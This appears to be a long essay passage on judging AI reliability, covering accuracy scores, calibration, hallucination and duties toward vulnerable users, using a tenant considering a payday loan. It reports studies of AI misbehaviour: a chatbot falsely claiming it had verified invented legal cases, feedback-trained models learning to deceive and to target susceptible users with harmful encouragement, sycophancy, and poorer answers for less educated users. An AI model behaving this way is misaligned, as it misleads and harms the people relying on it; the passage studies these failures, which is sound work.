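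Computational reliabilism handles rare but grave failures poorly, because it counts a system as reliable if its outputs are right more often than not. Durán and Pozzi imagine a medical system that generally agrees with cancer specialists but tells one patient with cancer that they are healthy. The system still counts as reliable, though doctors might reasonably reconsider using it. A stricter threshold for dangerous tasks would help, but the theory doesn't supply one. Durán and Pozzi also worry that people seldom have all the relevant evidence, so they can rely too heavily on the few indicators they do have.

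Outside checks face the same regress as transparency. Durán and Formanek require the checks themselves to be reliable, and they admit they can't say where this chain of checks ends. Outside checks still have a practical advantage. A validation study and a debate among specialists don't depend on each other, so a fault in one doesn't invalidate the other.

Goldman's theory also allows a belief to be justified when the believer has no idea that its source is reliable. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) rejects this and defends the view that people need reasons they can access themselves. Whichever view is right, the tenant needs such reasons in practice. An assistant's reliability doesn't help users decide whether to trust it if they can't detect that reliability, and the tenant isn't going to read a validation study before Friday. Someone else has to check the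 assistant and pass on the result in a usable form, such as a score.

### What a reliability score measures

Consider a tool that flags some cases for attention, as a screening tool might flag families for investigation. Its precision is the share of flagged cases that are true cases. Its recall is the share of true cases that it flags. If TP stands for true cases flagged, FP for false alarms and FN for true cases missed, then:

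- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. It is their harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the lower of the two, so a tool can't get a high score by flagging everybody.

Suppose a tool catches 90% of true cases and correctly clears 90% of the rest. The table shows its results for 1,000 people when half are true cases and when only 2% are.

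| | 500 true cases | 20 true cases |
|---|---|---|
| True cases flagged | 450 | 18 |
| True cases missed | 50 | 2 |
| False alarms | 50 | 98 |
| Others cleared | 450 | 882 |
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.26 |

The tool recognises true cases equally well in both columns, but where they are rare, more than five in six of its flags are false alarms. A developer who tested it on a sample in which half the people were true cases could truthfully advertise an F1 of 0.90 to an agency whose own F1 would be 0.26. Overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, since it is 90% in both columns, and a tool that flagged nobody in the second group would be 98% accurate.

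Reporting the two 90% rates separately would be more useful, because neither depends on how common true cases are. An agency that knew how common they were among its own clients could then calculate the precision. The two rates may still not hold if the new population differs in other ways, for instance if its true cases are harder to recognise.

Dorsch and Deroy want systems to show people such scores, but they treat F1 as a measure of the system's confidence in a particular answer. F1 can't measure that, because a tool has one F1 score for a whole set of cases. A screener deciding about one family needs an estimate for that family.

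### Do scores help people?

Showing people how likely a system is to be right in each case can help them judge when to rely on it. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. For each of 40 predictions, participants could keep their own answer or go with a model's. Half the participants saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. They went with the model considerably more often when its confidence was above 80%, while the other participants went with it about as often when its confidence was low as when it was close to 100%.

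However, their decisions didn't become significantly more accurate. Participants were right 65% of the time by themselves, and the model was right 75% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that both did poorly on the same cases, so people who rightly doubted the model had no better answer of their own. Dorsch and Deroy cite this experiment as evidence of higher accuracy, but it found no significant improvement. With only 36 people in each group, it could have missed a small gain.

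*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats complementarity, where a person and an AI do better together than either does alone, as one indicator that their joint output is reliable. Zhang's participants didn't achieve this, even when the model's confidence was low. Results might be better where people have information that the model lacks.

Accuracy scores for a whole model seem to help less. Zhang and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Lai and Tan, in which people tried to detect deception with help from a model that was right 87% of the time, against 51% for people alone. Features such as the model's accuracy score made participants more willing to accept its answers, whether right or wrong. Their results improved because the model was much more accurate than they were, but they hadn't learned when to doubt it.

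People can also give a score too little weight. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), researchers told participants that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. Participants who had seen its answers were right only 49.8% of the time, and 48.8% once they had also seen its explanations. If the AI performed as it had before, they would have done better to copy it every time. The more confident they were in their own answer, the less likely they were to adopt a conflicting one from the AI.

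Scores have limits that better presentation can't remove, because the cases a system handles in use always differ somewhat from the test cases. The test data may be old or leave out some groups, and people may deliberately feed the system misleading inputs. A critic of Dorsch and Deroy points out that someone also has to choose which score to report, and that this choice can be biased even when every number is correct. Users could trust engineers and regulators to choose well, or rely on the law and market competition to make them do so. The critic argues that a machine responsive to moral norms might also help, if anyone could build one, and that moral trust in AI would then have some use.

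For a screening tool, this is a small role that honest people could fill. The argument is stronger for chatbots, because no set of scores covers everything users ask.

### Why the usual checks fail with chatbots

People had ways of judging unfamiliar sources long before AI. Magnus considers five and argues that none of them works well with chatbots.

The simplest way to judge whether a source is reliable is to ask whether it is an authority. Magnus thinks a chatbot can't be one, because it models how people write and not the world they write about. In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers for citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had confirmed them in legal databases, which it couldn't consult.

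Readers also judge a source by its style. Someone who writes like a physicist usually knows some physics, but a language model can produce the style without the knowledge. Judging whether a claim is plausible works better, at least for ruling claims out. For example, ChatGPT told Magnus that the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, which a reader can reject because Popper and Lewis don't match the names Rudner and Douglas. But plausibility is a poor reason to accept a chatbot's claim, because chatbots don't reliably distinguish guesses from assertions.

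Readers can also test a source on things they already know. This works with people because their knowledge is unlikely to run out exactly where the reader's does. ChatGPT, though, could give Magnus a good account of inductive risk, a much-discussed topic in the philosophy of science, and then a false account of the obscure thesis related to it. Finally, readers can compare several sources, but asking the same chatbot again, or a similar one, adds little, and readers who also consult conventional sources may not need the chatbot.

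Parts of this argument are out of date. Magnus tested chatbots from 2023. Assistants can now search the web and link to their sources, so the tenant can open the lender's page and read the charge. Even at the time, researchers had found that a language model trained on games of Othello contained a representation of the board. Magnus replies that this model, unlike a chatbot, learned only from game records. The problem with testing a source on familiar topics remains. Even if the assistant gets the arithmetic right, the tenant can't infer that it knows how much notice a local landlord has to give.

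A smooth conversation can also discourage people from checking at all. In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Richard Heersmink and colleagues point out that a chatbot calls itself "I", refers to earlier parts of the conversation and seems to pause for thought, so users may come to treat it as something like a person. With practice, they also stop noticing the chatbot, as a carpenter stops noticing a hammer, and focus only on the task.

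Heersmink and colleagues connect misplaced trust in chatbots to theories of testimony. The philosopher Tyler Burge holds that we may accept an intelligible statement unless we have reason to doubt it, because intelligibility is a sign of a rational source. Other philosophers require positive evidence that a speaker is reliable, but people easily mistake confidence and fluency for such evidence. A chatbot's answers can be intelligible, confident and fluent but still false. These theories explain more about how misplaced trust could arise than about how often it does, and users who know that chatbots make things up have a reason to doubt them.

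People who can't follow an expert's reasoning can still ask about the expert's track record, reputation among other experts, and interests. These checks are harder to apply to a chatbot. GPT-4, an early OpenAI model, outperformed most human candidates on law and medical exams, but a model may do worse on subjects that are rare in its training data, and users can't see what that data contained. Specialists can't fully vouch for a model either, because they often can't explain why a prompt produced a particular answer. Users may also see no sign of commercial interests, such as a referral fee for a recommendation.

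Heersmink and colleagues recommend that developers publish more about their training data, make chatbots seem less like people, and have them point to sources and indicate how confident they are. They accept that such reminders would interrupt the conversation and that developers would have to strike a balance. A tenant about to act on a chatbot's claim about eviction law probably wouldn't mind the interruption.

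### Could a general-purpose assistant have one score?

Magnus doubts that a single percentage of true statements would mean much for a chatbot. The figure would vary with the topic and the wording of the question, and developers keep changing the product. In March 2023, Heersmink asked ChatGPT when Leonardo painted the *Mona Lisa*, and it answered 1815, almost three centuries after Leonardo's death. By July it answered 1502.

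A reliability score can still be informative if the developer specifies what it covers. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a model's reliability as the probability that it will complete a given number of future tasks without failure, in specified subject areas and conditions of use. The number of tasks matters because an assistant that is right 95% of the time has only about a 60% chance of answering ten questions in a row correctly, if its errors are independent.

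The mix of subjects matters as much as the mix of cases did for the screening tool. Suppose an assistant is right about loan arithmetic 98% of the time and about local housing law 70% of the time. Someone who asks nine arithmetic questions for every legal one will get correct answers about 95% of the time, while someone who asks equal numbers of each will get them 84% of the time. Neither average helps a tenant decide whether to trust its answer about eviction. Separate scores for each subject would be more useful, with dates to show which version the developer tested.

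A developer can also test the whole procedure in which a model is used. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) gives the example of AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins and other molecules. It sometimes predicts a neat fold for part of a protein that has no fixed shape, so it generates many candidate structures, ranks them using a component trained to predict errors, and marks the doubtful regions of the best one. The developers tested those marks on proteins that were not in the training data. Scientists can therefore rely on the procedure even though the model still makes mistakes. An operator could similarly have the assistant work out loan charges with a calculator and compare the result with the lender's published terms.

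Any such score also depends on what the developer counts as a failure. If only false statements count, an assistant's failure to mention a cheaper loan won't affect the score. A developer could count such omissions too, but would first have to decide what a good adviser should have mentioned.

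## Can an AI system recognise and report its own limits?

Even with a separate accuracy score for each subject, the tenant can't judge a particular answer. If an assistant is right about local housing law 70% of the time, its statement that the landlord must give fourteen days' notice could still be wrong. The tenant needs a warning attached to any doubtful answer, and to give one, the system needs some way to tell which answers those are. Psychologists call the human version of this ability metacognition, which means assessing the quality of one's own information and acting on the assessment.

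### What knowing one's limits involves

Dorsch and Deroy hold that a system can't be consistently competent without something like metacognition. The system has to take its own decision as an input, compare it with an internal model of its performance, evaluate the result, and use the evaluation to correct the model and its later decisions. They call such a machine "quasi-metacognitive" because current systems may lack abilities that many experts consider part of cognition, such as genuine causal reasoning.

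They think many systems already qualify, because common machine-learning methods output a probability with each classification. That is a low standard. The Allegheny child-welfare tool uses logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors and converts the total into a probability, with no step that checks the decision afterwards. The loop they describe operates mainly in training, when software adjusts the weights to reduce errors. Their suggestion that a system should explain its confidence is more useful. The tool might report that it is 90% confident in a score of 18 because of a parent's recent drug charges, and that its confidence would be 20% without them. A screener who knows that the prosecutor has dropped the charges can then discount the score.

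Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) ask for more in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*. They distinguish being right from recognising where one's reliability ends, which philosophers call second-order competence and they call epistemic humility in AI. An assistant that states the fourteen-day rule without qualification and happens to be right lacks this humility, while one that gives the wrong rule but marks it as unverified has it. A standard disclaimer under every reply doesn't count. The system has to tell users what to do about the doubt and maintain the warning when they press it.

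ChatGPT invented cases that lawyers then cited, and it later assured them that the cases were real. A more cautious first answer wouldn't have prevented that assurance. Karnatak and colleagues also cite MetaMedQA, a medical test that checks whether models notice when the correct answer is missing from the options. Models that scored well on ordinary medical exams didn't always notice. Citations can't make up for false certainty either, because users who see no sign of doubt have little reason to open them.

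Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, argue that metacognition is central to what they call wise AI. They describe wisdom as a set of abilities for problems that calculation can't settle, because values conflict, nobody can assign probabilities, or the situation is too unfamiliar. People approach such problems with rules of thumb, stories and formal procedures, which often lead to different answers. Metacognition involves looking for missing information, choosing between conflicting strategies and checking that the outcome makes sense. One of their examples is a world-class cardiologist who consults a junior colleague because the colleague knows more about the patient's history. They expect better metacognition to make AI more robust, explainable, cooperative and safe, though they argue largely by analogy with people.

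The tenant's question "What should I do?" is a problem of this kind. An assistant could accurately estimate how likely each claim about a loan is to be true and still not notice that it hadn't asked about the tenant's other debts. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that existing tests of machine metacognition focus on confidence in well-defined tasks, so most of the evidence is about the narrower skill of estimating confidence.

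### Measuring stated confidence

The simplest way to find out how sure a model is about an answer is to ask it for a percentage. The percentages are calibrated if they match the model's actual accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. To measure calibration error, a tester sorts answers into groups by stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions:

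| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |
| 75% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 5 points |
| 55% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 0 points |

The calibration error is 0.5 × 15 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 9 percentage points, or 0.09. Most of it comes from the answers the assistant was most confident in.

A low calibration error doesn't guarantee useful warnings. The assistant got 72 of the 100 questions right, so it could have reduced this error to zero by stating 72% confidence every time, but its users would have learned nothing about which answers to check. The tenant mainly needs an assistant that can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Psychologists call this ability sensitivity and distinguish it from bias, a general tendency to be too confident or not confident enough.

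The Brier score takes into account both whether an answer is right and how confident the system was in it. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A wrong answer given with 95% confidence adds 0.90 to the total before averaging, and one given with 55% confidence adds 0.30. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) used this score to test leading models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Two models did better than the human tester, though a single tester is weak evidence of how models compare with people. Larger models and longer reasoning generally improved the results, but newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

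### Other ways to detect doubt

A developer can also ask a model the same question more than once and see whether the answers agree. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it declined to answer. The researchers used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and four models that newer ones have since replaced. The shares of wrong answers below follow from the published accuracy and net scores:

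| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

For GPT-5, the check removed 30 wrong answers per 100 questions, but also 7 right ones. Like any check that reruns the model, it misses errors the model repeats, and it requires three runs instead of one.

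A third method uses the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. The developer records them as the model answers questions, and trains a small program called a probe to predict from them whether each answer is right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier paper by the same group, cites research showing that activations carry information about accuracy and uncertainty. A probe can therefore detect uncertainty that doesn't show in the model's wording. But the developer needs questions with known answers to train the probe, and it may work less well on other kinds of question. Users can't run a probe on a commercial assistant because they have no access to its activations.

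Developers can also train a model to report doubt or decline to answer. Much recent training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a numerical reward for each output. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that rewarding only correct answers often damages calibration, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a known answer. In their method, the model states its confidence, and the Brier penalty is subtracted from a reward of 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. A right answer given with 90% confidence scores 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. A wrong answer scores −0.81 if the model was 90% confident, but only −0.01 if it was 10% confident. They report that this method improved both accuracy and calibration.

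A model trained to report its confidence must also be rewarded for correct answers. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) includes a test that rewarded a model only for the quality of its confidence estimates. The model's calibration error fell from 0.506 to 0.005, which is almost perfect, but its accuracy fell from 9% to zero. Its calibration error was low because it gave almost no confidence to its answers, all of which were wrong.

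### Why models guess

When a model confidently states a plausible falsehood, AI researchers call it a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations partly to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Unlike spelling, people's birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn. Under simplified assumptions, the researchers prove that a model's error rate on such facts after this stage should be at least roughly the share that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of all the birthdays wrong.

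OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, the company's summary of the research, says that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because later training could teach the model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues say hallucinations persist because of how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while a model that admits ignorance has none. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth gave only partial credit.

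Two older OpenAI models illustrate the effect. On SimpleQA, o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made more than three times as many errors. When the researchers told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy without that instruction came from declining more questions, not from having less knowledge.

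The remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. A model with probability p of being right can expect to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

if it answers. This is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% sure should answer, because it can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, while one that is 70% sure should abstain, because it can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1 point, and a threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9.

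Stating the penalty lets the same model guess freely in a quiz and hold back when errors would do serious harm. It also lets a tester check whether the model adjusts. But users rarely state a threshold, and the right one depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The tenant could lose their home by relying on the wrong notice period, while a wrong date for the first payday loan would do no harm. An assistant has to infer the threshold from the conversation, or its operator has to set one in advance. The scoring rule also does not account for useful answers that fall between a claim and a refusal, such as "often fourteen days, but check with the local court".

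### How current models perform

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested the four models in their table with the rule. All of them abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but not often enough. Without the consistency check, every model scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so each would have done better by never answering.

Some open models answer almost as often when told to meet a stricter confidence threshold. *Good Memory Has ECC* (2026) tested two versions of InternVL3.5, a model that processes images and text, by telling them to answer only if they were more than 25% confident in one run and more than 80% confident in another. The smaller version answered 100% of 644 questions at the 25% threshold and 99.8% at the 80% threshold. The larger answered 99.2% and 98.4%. At the 80% threshold, both were right about 82% of the time, so a model that couldn't tell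 which of its answers were doubtful would have been justified in answering everything. This suggests that the models either couldn't identify their likely errors or didn't use that ability.

The leading commercial models have improved quickly at recalling facts without making things up. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge in areas including law, health and business. A model's score is its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for abstaining. When the testing company Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored slightly above zero. GPT-6 Astra later led an updated ranking with 44. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 now leads it with 67.

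Even with that score, Claude Fable 5.2 gives many false answers. It is right on 79% of the questions, so a net score of 67 means it is wrong on about 12%. It abstains or gives a partial answer on the remaining 9%. When it doesn't answer correctly, it therefore gives a wrong answer about 57% of the time (12 out of 21). Artificial Analysis calls this figure the hallucination rate, and it is only 4% for two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. A user who wants as many right answers as possible might prefer Claude, while one who can't check the answers might prefer a Gemini model.

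A low hallucination rate doesn't by itself show that a model recognises its limits, because a model can achieve one by refusing to answer nearly every question. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the earlier question set, at 1%. These figures also measure what models recall, so an assistant that can search the web may do better. But a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing.

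### Self-monitoring or imitation?

A model could learn to express doubt without monitoring itself. People often hedge when they write about obscure subjects, so a model might hedge whenever a question mentions one, even if it can answer correctly. Its hedging would be self-monitoring only if it depended on whatever inside the model makes that particular answer likely to be right or wrong. Developers could test this by training a model on one obscure fact and asking about it before and afterwards. The subject would still be obscure, so a model that only copied human hedging would keep hedging, while one that monitored itself would become more confident.

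Johnson and colleagues suspect that ordinary training favours imitation, because it rewards a model's output and not the reasoning behind it. A model trained this way might make the decisions a wise person would without being metacognitively wise. They suggest rewarding a model only when both its strategy and its answer are right. The evidence they survey is mixed. In some experiments, models could monitor and control part of their own internal activity, but models also produce made-up explanations of their reasoning that don't match the process that led to the answer.

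Johnson and colleagues discuss a theory that humans don't observe their own reasons either, but infer them afterwards from what they did. If this is right, it is too strict to require that an AI system observe its own workings before its reports of doubt can be trusted, since no human adviser would meet that standard. Karnatak and colleagues avoid the issue by judging whether a system's outputs work as signals of uncertainty, without assuming that the system believes or knows anything.

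If an assistant's "70% sure" answers about housing law are right 70% of the time in the developer's tests, a tenant can rely on that figure for similar questions, however the assistant produces it. People use weather forecasts in much the same way. How the assistant produces the figure matters when a question only looks similar to those tested. Suppose the tenant rents a room from a relative, and different eviction rules apply. An assistant that has learned to hedge on unusual topics may see an ordinary question about notice and answer confidently. One whose doubt depends on what it actually knows is more likely to notice the gap. Self-monitoring is useful because its warnings are more likely to hold up in new cases, and developers can test for that without settling whether machines have minds.

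An admission of ignorance can also be false. Karnatak and colleagues discuss IatroBench, a test that gave models the same medical problems, phrased as questions from patients and from doctors. In one case, a model gave a psychiatrist detailed guidance on reducing the dose of a drug but only referred a patient with the same problem to a professional. The model could evidently supply the guidance, so a patient who took the referral as a sign that it couldn't would have misunderstood its limits. A humble system has to distinguish between lacking an answer and withholding one.

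### What users and operators do with doubt

Warnings about an AI system's limits help only if people interpret them correctly. Karnatak and colleagues describe AVA-AI, an assistant that answers professionals' questions from a fixed collection of reports. When the collection held about 50 reports, the assistant declined to answer 40–70% of the time, and users concluded that it wasn't very capable. After the collection grew to more than 4,000 World Bank reports, refusals fell below 10% and users began to read them as a sign of insufficient evidence. This wasn't a controlled experiment, since the assistant had also become far more useful, but it suggests that people take "I don't know" seriously from a source that can usually answer.

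Wrong confidence figures can also mislead the people who pay attention to them. In Zhang and colleagues' census experiment, participants who followed the model when it showed high confidence would have done worse if that confidence had been misplaced. Other people disregard warnings. Kalai and colleagues suggest that, in many applications, withholding a doubtful answer may be better than labelling it as doubtful.

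Operators have commercial reasons not to build systems that recognise and report their limits. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that training on human ratings rewards confident replies whether or not they are correct, and customers may also prefer such replies. AVA-AI's early users show that people can see an honest refusal to answer as a sign of a poor product. Caution can also lower the accuracy scores that companies publish when they release a model, and checking answers for consistency means paying for extra computation on every question. Operators have the opposite incentive when rankings penalise wrong answers or when professional customers would bear the consequences of an error.

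Referral fees add to the incentive for an assistant to sound sure. An honest assistant might tell the tenant that it has compared only three lenders and that a local credit union could be cheaper. If the tenant then borrows from the credit union, the operator loses its fee.

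## What does an AI system owe to vulnerable users?

An assistant that warns the tenant about doubtful answers can still exploit the tenant's fear. How much an assistant must do to protect vulnerable users depends partly on who counts as vulnerable.

### Who is vulnerable?

Everyone is vulnerable in one sense. *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability* (Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds, 2012) accepts that vulnerability is part of being human, because people have bodies that can be hurt and depend on each other for care. Anyone who asks an assistant something they can't check is vulnerable to a wrong answer. But vulnerability that everyone shares gives no reason to take more care with some users than with others.

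Policymakers often list groups at higher risk. The Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of principles for research on human subjects in the United States, named racial minorities, the economically disadvantaged, the very sick and people in institutions. Lists for AI commonly include children and older adults. Such lists are easy to apply, but they miss some people who need protection and restrict others who don't. The tenant may have had a steady income until last month and fit no listed group, while a retired banker of 75 counts as an older adult but is in little danger from a payday lender. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a 78-year-old who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse. If a system applies the strictest rule for any group a person belongs to, someone with several needs gets the most restricted service.

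The bioethicist Florencia Luna describes vulnerability as layers that a person can gain and lose. *Vulnerability in the Context of Migration* repeats her example of a woman who is vulnerable because she lives in a country that limits reproductive rights, not simply because she is a woman, and who is more vulnerable if she is also poor and illiterate. *Situational vulnerability within mental healthcare* explains that a "trigger" is a condition that turns a layer from a possible problem into an actual one. Some layers also have cascading effects, which make other layers worse. The tenant's layers include having no savings and knowing little about credit, and the rent demand is the trigger. An expensive loan could start a cascade, because repaying it would leave less for next month's rent.

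Products can also create vulnerability. Rogers and colleagues call vulnerability "pathogenic" when it comes from an abusive or unjust relationship, or from an attempt to help that makes matters worse. For instance, people with cognitive disabilities need carers, which exposes them to abuse by those carers. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026) applies the idea to companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or partner. The provider designs a persona that becomes more intimate over time, trains it to keep people engaged, and can change it at will. The provider therefore helps create the dependence that makes such a change painful.

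Xu and colleagues make vulnerability the starting point for the ethics of AI systems that talk as if they cared. They want developers to look for vulnerable situations instead of vulnerable people. A situation combines the user's condition, the topic, the pattern developing in the conversation, and product features such as memory or an incentive to keep people talking. The same person can be safe in one conversation and at risk in the next. This contextual vulnerability is a temporary susceptibility to harm that arises from the interaction between a user and a particular system.

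### Why dependence creates duties

People often explain special duties by commitments, such as the ones a doctor makes on taking a patient. Goodin, in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), argues that they come from the other person's dependence. As Rogers and colleagues present it, the argument has three steps:

1. To be vulnerable is to be susceptible to harm to one's interests, and people are vulnerable to particular agents in particular respects.
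2. Agents ought to protect the interests of those who are especially vulnerable to their actions and choices.
3. The more an agent can affect someone's interests, the greater its responsibility to protect them.

Goodin's view helps with a case that is difficult for Hawley's theory of commitments. An operator may state in its terms of service that its assistant doesn't give financial advice, which makes it doubtful that the operator has committed itself to anything. On Goodin's view, the operator may still owe the tenant something despite the disclaimer, because the tenant depends on the answer anyway.

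Goodin holds that how the dependence arose makes no difference. The philosopher Eva Kittay disagrees, and companion chatbots are a case in her favor. An operator has some duty to take care with a tenant who comes to it already in debt, but it plausibly owes more to a lonely man whose dependence its product created, such as a warning before it changes the chatbot's persona. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) similarly holds designers responsible when they encourage emotional attachment that leads to deception and manipulation.

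Rogers and colleagues also object that a principle of protection includes too little about autonomy, and so encourages paternalism, meaning interference with people's choices for their own good. They think we should protect vulnerable people in ways that support their ability to run their own lives.

With that correction, Goodin's argument supports at least four duties. An agent should not use its power against someone who depends on it, so an assistant should not exploit vulnerable users. It should not serve some groups worse than others, since people with few other sources of advice depend on it most. Because layers of vulnerability come and go, a check at sign-up can't identify everyone at risk, so the assistant has to notice signs of risk as they appear. And since an assistant can't pay someone's rent or sit with them in hospital, it sometimes has to bring in human help.

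### Do not exploit

If the tenant writes at midnight that they feel sick with worry, an exploitative assistant might reply that a lender can approve them in ten minutes and that the offer ends tonight. Both claims may well be true. A better assistant would state what the loan costs, mention rent relief and credit unions, and point out that the tenant can decide in the morning.

The duty restricts the assistant's methods but leaves the tenant's options open, so it need not be paternalistic. An adult may know all this and still want the loan, and the assistant can still explain how to apply. Hiding payday lenders from poor people would treat them as incompetent. Xu and colleagues ask systems to keep alternatives visible and never to present a recommendation as the caring option. They also say that a system should never treat agreement as authorisation, because people under pressure can sound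 sure. As a general rule this goes too far, since it leaves the tenant no way to show that they have made up their mind. The risk that someone is agreeing under pressure is a better reason to check that they have seen the alternatives.

Developers can produce exploitative behaviour without intending it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small Meta model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most rewarded sound advice, but some, whom the researchers described as gullible or overdependent, rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice,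 because treating the two groups differently earned the most reward.

Ordinary testing can miss such behaviour. If a model misbehaves only with that 2%, a tester who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). The model's scores on standard tests of flattery and toxicity were no worse than before training. In the therapy setting, adding safety examples improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. In another setting, the model learned to lie about having made a booking. When the researchers filtered out harmful conversations, it stopped lying and instead talked users out of booking. When they let the therapy model reason before it replied, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so citing the user's welfare does not by itself make a model's advice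 safe.

The experiment's users were all simulated and gave clear signs of their character, so it shows what this kind of training can produce, not how often commercial assistants behave this way. A related failure soon occurred in a real product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days because it flattered people excessively. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believed that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. OpenAI didn't report that the model had singled out susceptible users.

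Users' approval is a poor guide partly because people like flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than humans did. In two experiments with 1,604 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced they were right and less inclined to make amends. They also trusted that model more and were more willing to use it again.

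Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies only if the system's purpose or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The tenant's case could meet these conditions if the assistant used their lack of money to push them into ruinous debt. A slightly overpriced loan probably wouldn't be harmful enough.

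The AI Act uses "vulnerability" in more than one sense, as the title of Galli and Novelli's *The Many Meanings of Vulnerability in the AI Act* (2024) indicates. In Article 5(1)(b), the term remains close to a list of groups. In its 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the European Commission accepts that temporary circumstances such as over-indebtedness can count as an economic situation. It excludes loneliness because anyone may experience it, though a separate ban on manipulative techniques may apply. Article 5(1)(b) therefore protects an indebted tenant better than a lonely user of a companion chatbot.

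### Do not serve some groups worse

Suppose two tenants ask an AI system how much notice a landlord must give. One writes like a lawyer and the other in halting English. The second may need shorter sentences, but the same law applies to both, and the system should warn both that it varies by place.

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested whether models meet this standard in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*. They placed short biographies of imaginary users before multiple-choice questions and compared the models' answers with those given without a biography. They used 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 from science exams. On the misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B were significantly less accurate for users with little education and for non-native speakers of English. The science results were less uniform, and GPT-4's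 small drop for less educated users was not significant. Overall, accuracy fell most for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers.

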